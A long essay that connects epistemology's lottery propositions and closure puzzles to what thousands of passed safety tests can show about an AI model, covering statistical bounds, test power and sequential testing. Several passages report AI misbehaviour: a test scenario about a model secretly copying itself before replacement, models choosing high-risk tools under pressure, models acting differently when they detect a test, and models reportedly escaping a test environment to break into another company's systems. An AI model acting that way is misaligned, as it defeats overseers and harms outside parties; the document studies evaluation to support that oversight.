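# Lottery propositions and whether passing tests can let anyone know that an AI model is not dangerous

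## Why we seem not to know that a lottery ticket will lose

Someone who holds one ticket in a very large lottery has excellent grounds for thinking it will lose, yet most people, including philosophers, will not say she knows it will lose. This is a long-standing puzzle in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers call "this ticket will lose" a lottery proposition, and they use the same name for other highly probable claims that rest only on odds or frequencies and that we hesitate to say we know.

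Claims of this sort also arise outside lotteries, and one possible example is the claim that an AI model is not dangerous. A developer may put a model through thousands of tests, see nothing harmful, and conclude that it has no dangerous disposition, meaning no tendency to do some specified harmful thing in some circumstances, whether or not those circumstances have yet come up. Whether the developer can know this, or is only likely to be right, like the ticket-holder, depends on what is wrong with the ticket-holder's belief. Philosophers disagree about that.

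### One ticket in a million

Suppose that a fair lottery sells one million tickets and will draw exactly one winner on Saturday. Anna holds ticket 54. On Friday she works out that her ticket has a 99.9999 per cent chance of losing, and on that ground alone she comes to believe that it will lose. Suppose too that it does lose, so that her belief was true and she had a strong reason for it. Most people still say that she did not know on Friday that her ticket would lose.

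On Sunday Anna reads the winning number in the newspaper, sees that it isn't hers, and throws the ticket away. Almost everyone would say she now knows that her ticket lost. But newspapers misprint numbers and readers misread them, quite possibly more than one time in a million. If so, her belief on Friday that the ticket would lose was more probable, given her evidence, than her belief on Sunday that it had lost, yet only the Sunday belief was knowledge. *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure* (Ochoa Echeverria, 2024) gives everyday examples. We take ourselves to know that a shop is open because a neighbour said so, or that a colleague's name is Peter because we remember the introduction. Yet the chance that the neighbour or our memory is wrong may well exceed the chance of winning a lottery.

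The difference seems to lie in the kind of evidence. On Friday Anna had only statistical evidence, which supports a claim about one case only through the frequency or chance in a class that includes it. Her evidence about ticket 54 was the same as her evidence about every other ticket, including the winning one. The newspaper report, by contrast, was based on the draw itself. This difference is intuitive but hard to turn into a theory, and the main accounts of knowledge differ over what Anna lacked on Friday.

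### The safari and the ticket

Hawthorne (2004), in *Knowledge and Lotteries*, showed that our verdict about lottery tickets does not fit with what we ordinarily claim to know. Suppose Anna, a schoolteacher with modest savings, holds ticket 54 in Saturday's lottery, which has a prize of five million dollars. If a friend invites her on a safari this year, she will say that she can't afford it, and we would normally agree that she knows this. But if she will not be able to afford a safari this year, it follows that her ticket will not win. We credit Anna with knowing the ordinary proposition, "I will not be able to afford a safari this year", but deny that she knows the lottery proposition it entails, "my ticket will lose", although she needs only a moment's thought to get from one to the other.

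This is a problem because of a principle that epistemologists call closure. Roughly, anyone who knows something and competently deduces a consequence from it knows the consequence too. In *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (1990), Vogel gives the example that someone who knows her friend is wearing a yellow tie also knows that he is wearing a tie. The principle requires competent deduction because a student may know the axioms of geometry without knowing an obscure theorem that follows from them.

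Hawthorne distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the closure principle, both stated in a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Single-premise closure, the weaker version, holds that if a person knows p, and competently deduces q from p while still knowing p, then she knows q. Multi-premise closure holds that if she knows each of several propositions, and competently deduces q from all of them together while still knowing each, then she knows q.

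Multi-premise closure is much bolder than single-premise closure. If p entails q, then q is at least as probable as p, so a deduction from a single premise adds no risk of error, but a deduction from many premises can add a lot. Hill and Schechter point out in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief* that if two premises each have a probability of 0.9, their conjunction may have a probability as low as 0.8. With hundreds of premises, the conclusion may be almost certainly false.

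Anna's case relies only on the single-premise principle. We want to say that she knows she will not be able to afford a safari, that she does not know her ticket will lose, and that knowledge is closed under deduction from one premise. These three claims can't all be true.

A sceptic denies that Anna knows she will be unable to afford a safari, and says she knows at most that it is very likely. This view preserves closure and the common verdict that we do not know the ticket will lose. But it also implies that we do not know a great deal of what we thought we knew. If one ought to assert only what one knows, as many philosophers hold, then most of what we say in a day is improper.

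Another option is to say that Anna did know on Friday that ticket 54 would lose. This lets us keep ordinary knowledge and single-premise closure, but it goes against what most of us are inclined to say, and it creates a problem when combined with multi-premise closure. If the odds let Anna know that ticket 54 will lose, they should let her know the same about nearly every other ticket. She could then combine what she knows about each ticket and come to know that every ticket in a vast block will lose. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds that plainly wrong, and it is hard to disagree.

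The remaining option is to deny closure, as Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick did. According to the introduction to the debate *Is Knowledge Closed under Known Entailment?* (2014), Dretske pointed out that other attitudes, such as regret, are not closed in this way. A guest may regret having drunk three martinis without regretting that she drank something. He also described a father at a zoo who sees a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebras" and knows that it is a zebra. Dretske thought the father does not know that it is not a mule which the zoo's staff have cleverly disguised, since a disguised mule would look just the same. Anyone who denies closure has to accept sentences such as "Anna knows that she won't be able to afford a safari this year, but she doesn't know whether she will win five million dollars on Saturday". Such sentences are usually called "abominable conjunctions", and the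 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* has a section on them.

Contextualists hope to avoid all three drawbacks. They hold that the standard for "knowing" something varies with the conversation. While Anna and her friend are talking about holidays and nobody has the lottery in mind, the standard is low, and by that standard she knows both that she can't afford the safari and that she won't win. When someone brings up the ticket, the standard rises, and by the higher standard she knows neither. Closure holds by either standard. One worry is that ordinary speakers, who feel that they use the word in one sense, would have to be unaware of large changes in what they mean by it.

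### Parked cars and heart attacks

Vogel showed that the sceptic's argument affects nearly everyone, not only people who hold lottery tickets. Suppose you parked your car a few hours ago on Avenue A, a side street in a large city, and you clearly remember where. Do you know where your car is? Most of us would say yes. Thieves steal hundreds of cars a day in the big American cities. Do you know that nobody has stolen yours and driven it away? Many people now say no, although "my car is on Avenue A" entails "nobody has driven my car away from Avenue A".

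Vogel compares parking in such a city to entering a lottery in which the prize is to lose one's car. He finds three marks that the theft case and the real lottery share:

- There would be nothing abnormal about the unlikely outcome. Some car or other will go, and some ticket or other will win.
- The frequencies themselves give some small reason to think that the unlikely outcome will happen in this very case.
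- It would be arbitrary to believe that your own car is safe, or your own ticket a loser, and not to believe the same of all the others like it. Yet you can't consistently believe it of all of them, because you are sure that one of them will prove you wrong.

Many ordinary claims to knowledge follow the same pattern. You know who the president is, but you seem not to know that he has not had a fatal heart attack in the last five minutes. You know that the Golden Gate Bridge stands at the mouth of San Francisco Bay, but you seem not to know that a meteorite has not just demolished it. When a healthy fifty-year-old says that she will be at work tomorrow, her claim entails that she will not die of a heart attack tonight, and every night some healthy fifty-year-olds do. Baumann (2004) argues in *Lotteries and Contexts* that almost every ordinary proposition entails some lottery proposition. So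 if we cannot know lottery propositions and closure holds, we lose most of what we think we know about people, things and events that are not in front of us. Vogel calls this position semi-scepticism and finds it unpalatable.

Vogel argues that rejecting closure would not save ordinary knowledge. The trouble with the belief that nobody has stolen the car may be that there is a real possibility of error. If so, the belief that the car is on Avenue A has the same trouble, because the car won't be there if someone has stolen it. Or the trouble may be that it is arbitrary to believe this of one's own car and not of the neighbour's. If so, it is just as arbitrary to believe that one's own car is where one left it without believing the same of every other car in the city. If either defect destroys knowledge, it destroys the ordinary knowledge directly, without any appeal to closure. Someone who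 wants to save ordinary knowledge by rejecting closure therefore has to name a defect that the lottery proposition has and the ordinary proposition lacks. Adams, Barker and Figurelli (2012), in *Towards closure on closure*, think that this can be done. They side with Dretske and Nozick, who hold that a person knows something only if her belief tracks the truth, and they reject Vogel's and Hawthorne's arguments.

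Vogel suspects that we change our minds between the two questions. Psychologists have found that people treat very improbable events either as impossible or as more likely than they are, and that little more than a mention can move them from one attitude to the other. When we first think about the car, we treat the chance of theft as zero. When somebody reminds us of car thieves, we give that chance more weight, and many of us then take back the claim to know where the car is. This would explain why closure seems to fail even though it holds. It doesn't settle which attitude is right, and Vogel admits that he has no full account of what we know in these cases and doubts that there is one.

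Vogel thinks the pattern has limits. The disguised mule does not fit it, because nobody has told the father that some zoo has painted a mule, and it would be a very odd thing for a zoo to do. Vogel concludes that the father knows the animal is not a mule, because he knows what zoos are for and how much trouble the trick would be. The possibility that one is a brain in a vat falls outside the pattern for the same reason, since we know of no class of people that includes some brains in vats. On this view, a remote possibility is not enough to create the lottery pattern, and it matters whether we know that the thing happens to some members of the class.

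### Every ticket on a par

Hawthorne argues that we find it natural to deny that Anna knows because we engage in what he calls parity reasoning. We think of the proposition as the claim that one case out of a range of cases will not come about, and we see that we have no appreciably stronger reason for ruling out that case than for ruling out any other. It would be absurd to claim to know of each case that it will not come about, so we conclude that we do not know it of the original case.

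Hill and Schechter give the example of a lottery with 1,000 tickets, in which ticket 1000 will in fact win. I hold ticket 1, and my friends hold tickets 2 to 999. Suppose I know from the odds that ticket 1 will lose. I have the same grounds for thinking that each of my friends' tickets will lose, so I know that each of them will. By multi-premise closure, I then know that all 999 tickets will lose, and I can deduce, and so know, that ticket 1000 will win. But I have no more reason to think that ticket 1000 will win than that any other will, and the chance that the other 999 all lose is one in a thousand. The natural conclusion is that I never knew that ticket 1 would lose.

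The diagnosis explains our uneven treatment of Anna fairly well. When she thinks about ticket 54, she also thinks of the other 999,999 tickets, but when she thinks about the safari, she thinks of her salary and savings, and no range of equal cases comes to mind. A car owner can likewise think of her car simply as parked on Avenue A, or as one of the many thousands parked in the city tonight, some of which will be gone in the morning.

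Explaining why people reason in a certain way doesn't show that they reason well, and Hill and Schechter believe that parity reasoning is a fallacy. The mistake, they think, is conjoining the 999 things I know. Each has a probability of 0.999, but their conjunction has a probability of 0.001. If a person can know something that has a probability short of 1, there is no reason why knowledge should survive so many conjunctions. They also give an argument that doesn't involve lotteries. If you joined everything you know into one conjunction, it would be arrogant to claim to know it, however good your grounds for each part, because you also know that you sometimes make mistakes. This is a version of the preface paradox, named after the author who stands by every sentence in her book but apologises in the preface for the errors it must contain.

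The objection is serious, but it applies only to the version of parity reasoning that relies on multi-premise closure. Ruling out one of a thousand equal cases may seem arbitrary whether or not the conclusions can be combined. Smith starts from this thought in *The Arbitrariness of Belief*, where he states it for justified belief: if several hypotheses are mutually exclusive, cover all the possibilities and are equally supported by one's evidence, one is never justified in believing outright that a given one of them is false. He finds this plausible by itself, then argues that it applies far beyond lotteries.

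His example is a friend, generally trustworthy, who tells you that Vientiane is the capital of Laos. Say that this gives the claim a probability of 0.9. So far there are two cases, unequal ones, and it does not seem arbitrary to believe the likelier. Now think of the last time that anyone on Earth rolled a ten-sided die and got a single-digit number. There are nine possible results, 1 to 9, each with a probability of 1/9, and none of them has anything to do with Laos. Combine each result with the claim about Vientiane:

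- "Vientiane is the capital and the die showed 1" has a probability of 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, and so does each of the other eight combinations.
- "Vientiane is not the capital" has a probability of 0.1.

That makes ten equally probable cases. Believing your friend amounts to ruling out one of them, just like believing that your ticket in a ten-ticket lottery will lose. The method works for any probability that is a fraction below 1. If the claim has a probability of 19/20, you divide the possibilities in which it is true into 19 equally probable parts and leave its negation whole. Smith proves in an appendix that suitable parts always exist if any proposition with a probability above zero can be divided into less probable ones.

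If equally probable beliefs always have equal support, then nobody is justified in believing anything that her evidence leaves less than certain. The alternative is that a friend's testimony, or the sight of a red wall, gives a belief a kind of support that high probability alone cannot. Smith suspects that the alternative is right, though he grants that it is worth little until somebody explains what this further support is. He also cites an example from Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio that challenges anyone who hopes to confine the problem to lotteries. According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that a dropped marble will tunnel through the floor and come to rest under the house. Described that way, the marble's fall is a lottery with an immense number of tickets, and it is less clear that you know where it will land.

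Smith's argument concerns justified belief, and it belongs with an older problem that readers often confuse with Hawthorne's. This is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg set out in 1961. Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* presents it as a clash between three principles: it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough, it is rational to believe the conjunction of any two things it is rational to believe, and it is never rational to believe a contradiction. In a large lottery that is bound to have a winner, the first two principles make it rational to believe both that every ticket will lose and that one will win, which is a contradiction. Many philosophers respond by restricting the principle about conjunctions. In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, Smith would rather give up the idea that odds alone can justify believing that a single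 ticket will lose. The puzzle about knowledge, which Ochoa Echeverria traces to Gilbert Harman in 1968, does not depend on how the paradox is resolved. Even if Anna was rational on Friday to believe that she would lose, we can still ask why she did not know it.

### What people say when someone asks them

Philosophers who write about lotteries often claim that everybody shares their reaction. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, tested this claim with 500 native English speakers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. After discarding unusable answers, they had 269 participants in one survey and 168 in another. Participants read short stories about a man called Harry who believes that his lottery ticket has lost, answered a yes-or-no question about him, and said how confident they were.

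The larger survey asked only whether Harry was justified in believing that his ticket had lost. When he had missed the news and relied on the odds of winning, one in 14 million, 83 per cent said that he was justified. When he had watched the evening news and none of his numbers came up, 96 per cent did. Confidence differed more sharply. Of those who thought him justified, 44 per cent were totally confident when he had only the odds, and 85 per cent when he had seen the news. In a third story, Harry watched the news and then learned that a presenter had once read out the wrong results, an error with a one in a million chance of happening. The share who thought him justified fell to 89 per cent, perhaps because putting a number on the reliability of the news made it seem a little like a lottery. Asked whether Harry was justified in believing that the ticket had very likely lost, 94 per cent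 said yes whatever his evidence.

The smaller survey asked about knowledge, and here the answers were reversed. In 90 per cent of their answers participants said that Harry was justified, but in only 19 per cent did they say that he knew. The 19 per cent includes answers to a story in which a reliable news report says that the Mafia has rigged the draw, lengthening the odds; when participants were given only the odds, 16 or 17 per cent said that he knew. The size of the lottery hardly affected judgments of knowledge. At one chance in 10,000, 11 of 78 participants said that he knew, and at one chance in 10<sup>80</sup>, 15 of 86 did. Over the same range, the share who thought him justified rose from 82 to 97 per cent. People evidently adjust their view of justification to the odds but not their view of knowledge, as Vogel and others had claimed. Earlier work by Turri and Friedman had found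 much the same split, with about 90 per cent denying knowledge and about 80 per cent granting justification.

The contrast between odds and news reports comes only from the survey about justification. Ebert and colleagues did not ask whether Harry knows that he has lost after he has watched the news, so they have no figure for the judgement about knowledge that the puzzle depends on. They also regret not testing a very small lottery, say one chance in five, which might have shown where people begin to change their answers. The smaller survey had about 80 people in each sample. Still, the result counts against one popular way of explaining the puzzle away, which is that people deny that Harry knows because they think his belief unreasonable. If that were so, they would not call the belief justified nine times out of ten.

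### Those who say that Anna knows

A few philosophers agree with the one participant in six who granted Harry knowledge on the odds alone, but Ochoa Echeverria speaks of a wide consensus that we fail to know lottery propositions. Hill and Schechter are tempted to say that a person can know that her ticket will lose when it is one of ten million, provided that it does lose. They think that people are less reluctant to say this than Hawthorne supposes, and that the reluctance comes partly from parity reasoning and partly from the examples we have in mind when we think about knowledge, such as simple sums and the objects in front of us, which are unlike lottery tickets. They have to reject multi-premise closure, and they accept that they must then explain why it seems so obvious that we can add to our knowledge by putting together things we know.

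Hill and Schechter also have to answer an argument of Hawthorne's. If Anna knew on Friday that ticket 54 would lose, it seems she could reason that the ticket was worthless and sell it for a penny, which would be foolish. They reply that decisions depend on how confident one ought to be and only loosely on what one knows. With a one-in-a-million chance of winning five million dollars, the ticket is worth five dollars on average, so Anna would do well to keep it whether or not she knows it will lose.

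## What a record of passed tests shows about an AI model

Anna's belief about ticket 54 was one definite claim, but "the model is not dangerous" can mean several things, and passed tests support some of them much better than others.

Suppose that a firm plans to give its staff an AI assistant that can read and send email. The harm it fears is that the assistant will forward a confidential document to an outsider when nobody has asked it to. Before release, the developer draws 10,000 tasks at random, each independently of the others, from a large stock of tasks that the firm's staff have written. The developer runs the assistant on all of them and finds no case of the harm. Someone who then says that the assistant is not dangerous may be making any of four claims:

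- The next-output claim: the assistant's response to the next task will be harmless.
- The rate claim: the failure rate, meaning the chance of a harmful response to one task drawn from that stock, is below a stated figure, such as one in a thousand.
- The deployment claim: the assistant will produce no harmful response over the whole period in which the firm uses it.
- The absence claim: the assistant has no dangerous disposition, so there are no circumstances in which it tends to forward the documents, whether or not those circumstances ever arise.

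The absence claim is the strongest. If no circumstances lead the assistant to forward documents, it will forward none while the firm uses it and none in response to the next task, and its failure rate will be zero on any stock of tasks. The reverse inferences all fail. An assistant may do no harm in use because the request that would have triggered the harm never came, or because the firm withdrew the assistant after a week. The rate claim doesn't entail the next-output claim, since a one-in-a-million failure can happen on the next task. A harmless period of use doesn't entail a low failure rate, because a short run may avoid failure by chance.

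Language models complicate the absence claim because they choose each word by a weighted random draw in which the weights seldom reach zero. The assistant therefore has a minute chance of writing almost anything, just as a dropped marble has a minute chance of tunnelling through the floor, and a chance that small should not count as a tendency. The sensible reading of the absence claim is that the chance of the harm does not rise above some tiny cutoff in any circumstances. On this reading, the claim no longer strictly entails that the assistant will do no harm in use, but the remaining chance of harm is negligible if the cutoff is small enough for the number of uses. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) draws a similar distinction between a model's average risk on a stated distribution and its worst-case risk, the highest it reaches on any task in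 a family.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure what it is inclined to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon and yet refuse to. The email assistant can forward a confidential document, since forwarding documents is part of its job, so whether it is dangerous depends entirely on its propensities.

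Other cases depend on capability. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a capability evaluation is meant to put an upper limit on some measure of a model's risk in a given use. If the limit is low enough, nobody has to find out what the model is inclined to do, because a model that can't design a pathogen won't design one. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers this a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks confidence in it should fall as test results approach the level that would count as unsafe.

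A model can also have a propensity for harmful actions without the capability to carry them out. *PropensityBench* places models in 5,874 scenarios with simulated tools for tasks such as cyberattacks, and puts them under pressure, for example by making resources scarce. Models frequently chose the high-risk tools, even though they could not have performed the same actions unaided. Such a model may become dangerous once somebody gives it real tools.

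### Which of the claims is like a lottery ticket

Suppose the developer has somehow learned that the assistant forwards a confidential document on one task in a million. An employee now gives it a task picked at random from the stock. The response has a 99.9999 per cent chance of being harmless, the same as Anna's chance of losing, and the employee has the same kind of evidence as Anna. The case has all three of Vogel's marks. A failure would not be abnormal, since some tasks lead to one. The failure rate gives a small reason to expect a failure on this very task. It would also be arbitrary for the employee to believe that this response will be harmless without believing the same of every other, and she can't consistently believe it of all of them if the firm will run the whole stock. So the next-output claim is a lottery proposition once we know that the failure rate is above zero. After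 10,000 passes and no failures, however, the developer doesn't know that the rate is above zero, so the case is less like Anna's.

How likely the deployment claim is to be true depends on how long the firm uses the assistant. At one failure in a million tasks, the chance of harm over a hundred tasks is about one in 10,000, like the chance of winning with a hundred of Anna's tickets. Over ten million tasks, the claim that no harm will occur is almost certainly false, and if it is false, no one can know it.

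No draw decides whether the absence claim is true. Training has already fixed the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and either they give the assistant the tendency or they don't. But a lottery's result can also be fixed already. In the stories that Ebert and colleagues told their participants, the draw had taken place and Harry's ticket had lost, yet most participants denied that he knew it had lost. A more important difference is that we know what share of tickets win, but we don't know what share of any class of models is dangerous. If we knew that one in fifty of the models that pass 10,000 tests later turn out to be dangerous, "this model is not one of them" would be very similar to "this ticket will lose". Without such a figure, the absence claim is weak for another reason. The assistant would very probably have passed the tests even if it had the tendency,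 provided that the tendency showed itself rarely enough.

What a model does also depends on the software around it, not only on its weights. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit a common type of software flaw. At first it succeeded in 5 per cent of cases. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71 per cent of cases on a single attempt and in every case when allowed several. *Safety Cases* (2024) holds that a developer who argues that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm has to show a large margin of safety, since users may later add tools that nobody had at the time of testing. A claim that a model lacks an ability therefore has to specify which set-ups it covers.

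### Ten thousand passes and no failure

The mathematics of a clean record is simple. If the failure rate is p, the chance of a harmless response to one task is 1 − p, and the chance of harmless responses to n independent tasks is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find an upper bound on p, we ask how high it could be before a clean record became surprising. By convention, statisticians often set the limit at a chance of 5 per cent. For 10,000 tests we solve (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup> = 0.05, which gives

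p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10,000</sup> ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) states the general formula: after n tests without a failure, the upper bound is 1 − α<sup>1/n</sup>, where α is the chance of error that one accepts, here 0.05. There is a shortcut called the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand from 1983. One divides 3 by the number of tests, and this works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

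A model with a failure rate above 3 in 10,000 would fail at least one of 10,000 tests at least 95 per cent of the time. If a model passes all 10,000, the probability that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 is not necessarily 95 per cent, because that probability also depends on how probable the various rates were before the tests.

The table below shows how much we can learn from the 10,000 tests about models with different failure rates, and how many failures those rates would produce over ten million uses.

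| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 10,000 tests | Expected failures in ten million uses | Chance of at least one failure in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |

An assistant that failed once in a thousand tasks would have had about one chance in 22,000 of a clean record (first row), so the tests strongly support the claim that the rate is below one in a thousand. But an assistant that fails once in a million tasks passes all the tests 99 per cent of the time (fourth row), and over ten million uses it is almost certain to fail at least once. A rate of 3 in 10,000, which the tests do not quite exclude, would mean 3,000 harmful responses in the same ten million uses.

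Kaur measures the strength of a test result by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model were riskier divided by its probability if the model were safer. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. For an assistant that fails once in a million tasks and one that never fails, the ratio for 10,000 passes is 0.99, so the passes hardly help us tell the two apart, even though only the one that never fails is fit for ten million uses.

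### What the bound takes for granted

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, that the test tasks are like the tasks the model does in use, and that the scoring is correct.

Test writers often break the assumption of independence by producing a family of prompts from one template. If the assistant handles one version of a request safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so the later versions add little evidence. Kaur recommends a standard correction, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 tests are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Kaur warns that the correction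 is approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean record easier to get.

Counts of passed tests can also mislead in other ways. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. As Kaur points out, the testers had taken five responses to each prompt. The published figure is therefore a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, and no one can work out the rate per response from that figure. Similarly, an expert who probes a model a hundred times, choosing each probe based on the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred.

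The second assumption, that the tests resemble actual use, is harder to check. Kaur imagines a kind of task on which the assistant always fails, and which is almost absent from the tests but makes up most of the firm's real work. The assistant will probably pass every test and then fail on most days. A clean record on one distribution of tasks therefore puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless we know how the two are related. When Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This doesn't show that the two sets are poor tests of resistance to attack, because the queries came from ordinary users and the test prompts are meant to imitate attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them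 with.

Wu and colleagues consider a developer who wants guarantees for several environments at once. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of environments. If they overlap, a much smaller, well-chosen set of tests can cover them all. Testing the email assistant on the sales department's tasks may therefore reveal little about how it would handle the legal department's.

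Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's response to a description of a situation, even a faithful one, may be a poor guide to how it would act in the situation itself. In one of their examples, a test prompt states in a few sentences that a model's developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent built on the same model would have to infer the replacement from an email about an upgrade, mixed in with lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy, and it could use real tools to act on what it found. The two concede that their case is preliminary and that how well such answers predict agents' behavior is an open empirical question. The draw in the running example avoids part of the problem because the tasks come from the firm's own staff, but the draw would not help if a model behaved differently when it detected a test.

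Errors in scoring have more predictable effects. Suppose the developer's checking program reads the log of sent mail but ignores text pasted into calendar invitations. If half of the leaks occur through invitations, the program catches only the other half, and the true upper bound is about 6 in 10,000. If all of them occur that way, the 10,000 passes set no bound.

### One failure and any number of passes

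Suppose that on test 10,001 the assistant forwards a confidential document to an outsider, the developer checks the log, and repeating the task gives the same result. The absence claim, that there are no circumstances in which the assistant tends to do this, is then false, however many later tests the assistant passes. One such circumstance is enough to disprove the claim, but passed tests entail it only if they cover every possible circumstance. There are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of just twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

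Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about capabilities. A model that completes a task has shown that it can, so the test sets a lower bound on its abilities. A model that fails may have lacked only the right prompt, tool or further training, so they hold that failed attempts set no upper bound. A trap that tempts a model to misbehave can reveal a bad propensity, but it can't provide robust evidence that the model has none.

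Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this formally in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and estimate how dangerous a system is by the most severe danger that the tests detect. They assume that tests never detect a danger beyond the system's true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. How far it falls short depends on how well the tests detect dangers at each level of severity. If the tests detect dangers at a constant rate k along the scale, the chance that the estimate is at least d below the true level is e<sup>−kd</sup>. Where there are no tests, k is zero and the shortfall is certain. The model leaves out false alarms, which do occur, but it describes well what happens when testers search thoroughly for mild dangers and barely at all for severe ones.

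Wu and colleagues prove a more general limit. If a system gives wrong answers on only a few of its possible inputs, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs may need a number of tests comparable to the number of possible inputs divided by the number of wrong answers. With a trillion possible inputs and a hundred bad ones, that is about ten billion tests. They show that assuming the system is simple, and so has less room for odd exceptions, does not help in general for one natural class of simple systems, logical circuits of limited size. They conclude that a guarantee about every input requires some knowledge of how the system and the tasks are connected. This limit does not affect the rate claim, which concerns an average and needs only a fair sample.

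A single failure proves that the tendency exists, but it may be weak evidence of how often the assistant will fail. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one on which the failure rate is p and one on which it is half of p. With 10,000 tests, when p is about 7 in 100,000, a clean record is as strong evidence for the lower rate as exactly one failure is for the higher rate. For higher values of p, the clean record is stronger evidence, because if failures were that common we should have expected some. If p is high enough, even a single failure in 10,000 tests is evidence for the lower rate. A developer who reports one failure in 10,000 tests may have a better case for a low rate than one who reports no failures in a hundred, though only the first knows that the tendency exists.

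A failed test also doesn't show whether the same circumstances will come up in use, though occasionally this becomes clear at once. In July 2026, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Testing for absence

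A developer who can't establish that a dangerous capability is wholly absent may still be able to show that the model displays it less often than some agreed rate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a hypothesis test. They ask when independent trials with few or no successes justify concluding that the true rate is below a safety threshold, p<sub>0</sub>. A "success" here is a trial in which the model does the dangerous thing.

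For a record without successes, the test reduces to the formula already given. If the true rate were p<sub>0</sub>, the chance of no successes in n trials would be (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, and the developer may conclude that the rate is lower than p<sub>0</sub> if this chance is below 5 per cent. A record of 10,000 trials without a success passes the test for a threshold of one in a thousand. For a threshold of one in 10,000, the chance is 37 per cent, so the developer cannot conclude that the rate is below the threshold.

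Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also calculate the power of such tests, meaning the chance that a test will clear a model that deserves to be cleared. This chance can easily be too low. Suppose the maximum acceptable failure rate is 3 in 10,000 and the developer will clear the model only if it passes all 10,000 tests. A model with half that failure rate meets the agreed standard but has only a 22 per cent chance of passing them all.

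To save trials, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential procedure based on a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester keeps a running score of how well the results fit an unacceptable rate of harm compared with a lower, acceptable one. Each harmless result raises the score slightly, each harmful result lowers it sharply, and the tester stops when the score reaches an upper or lower limit. If the unacceptable rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is one in 10,000, with a 5 per cent chance of error each way, a test of fixed size needs about 6,300 trials and clears the model if no more than two results are harmful. The sequential test clears a model after about 3,270 trials if no results are harmful, and one harmful result adds about 2,560 to the number needed. The researchers say their procedure gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40 per cent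 fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

They also correct for the number of capabilities under test. A developer who checks for twenty dangerous capabilities and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error on each will, on average, wrongly clear one if all twenty are exactly at the threshold. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent by twenty, which raises the number of clean trials needed for each capability from about 3/p<sub>0</sub> to about 6/p<sub>0</sub>. Simes's correction is less strict.

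Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent had too little power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur reviewed eight test suites for harmful outputs rather than capabilities. At an assumed failure rate of one in a hundred, the power to detect that a new model fails half as often as an old one ranged from 15 per cent for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59 per cent for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. It was about 23 per cent for AdvBench and 19 per cent for HarmBench. Kaur cautions that comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. A model that fails once in a hundred tries has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 prompts in a row, and AdvBench has 520. For a model that fails once in 10,000 tries, the same test needs about 30,000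 prompts, far more than any of the suites has.

### Failures of one in a billion

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because they would require an impractical amount of testing. Engineers often quote a target of about one failure in a billion for such systems. If that means one failure in a billion hours of operation, then by the rule of three, showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years.

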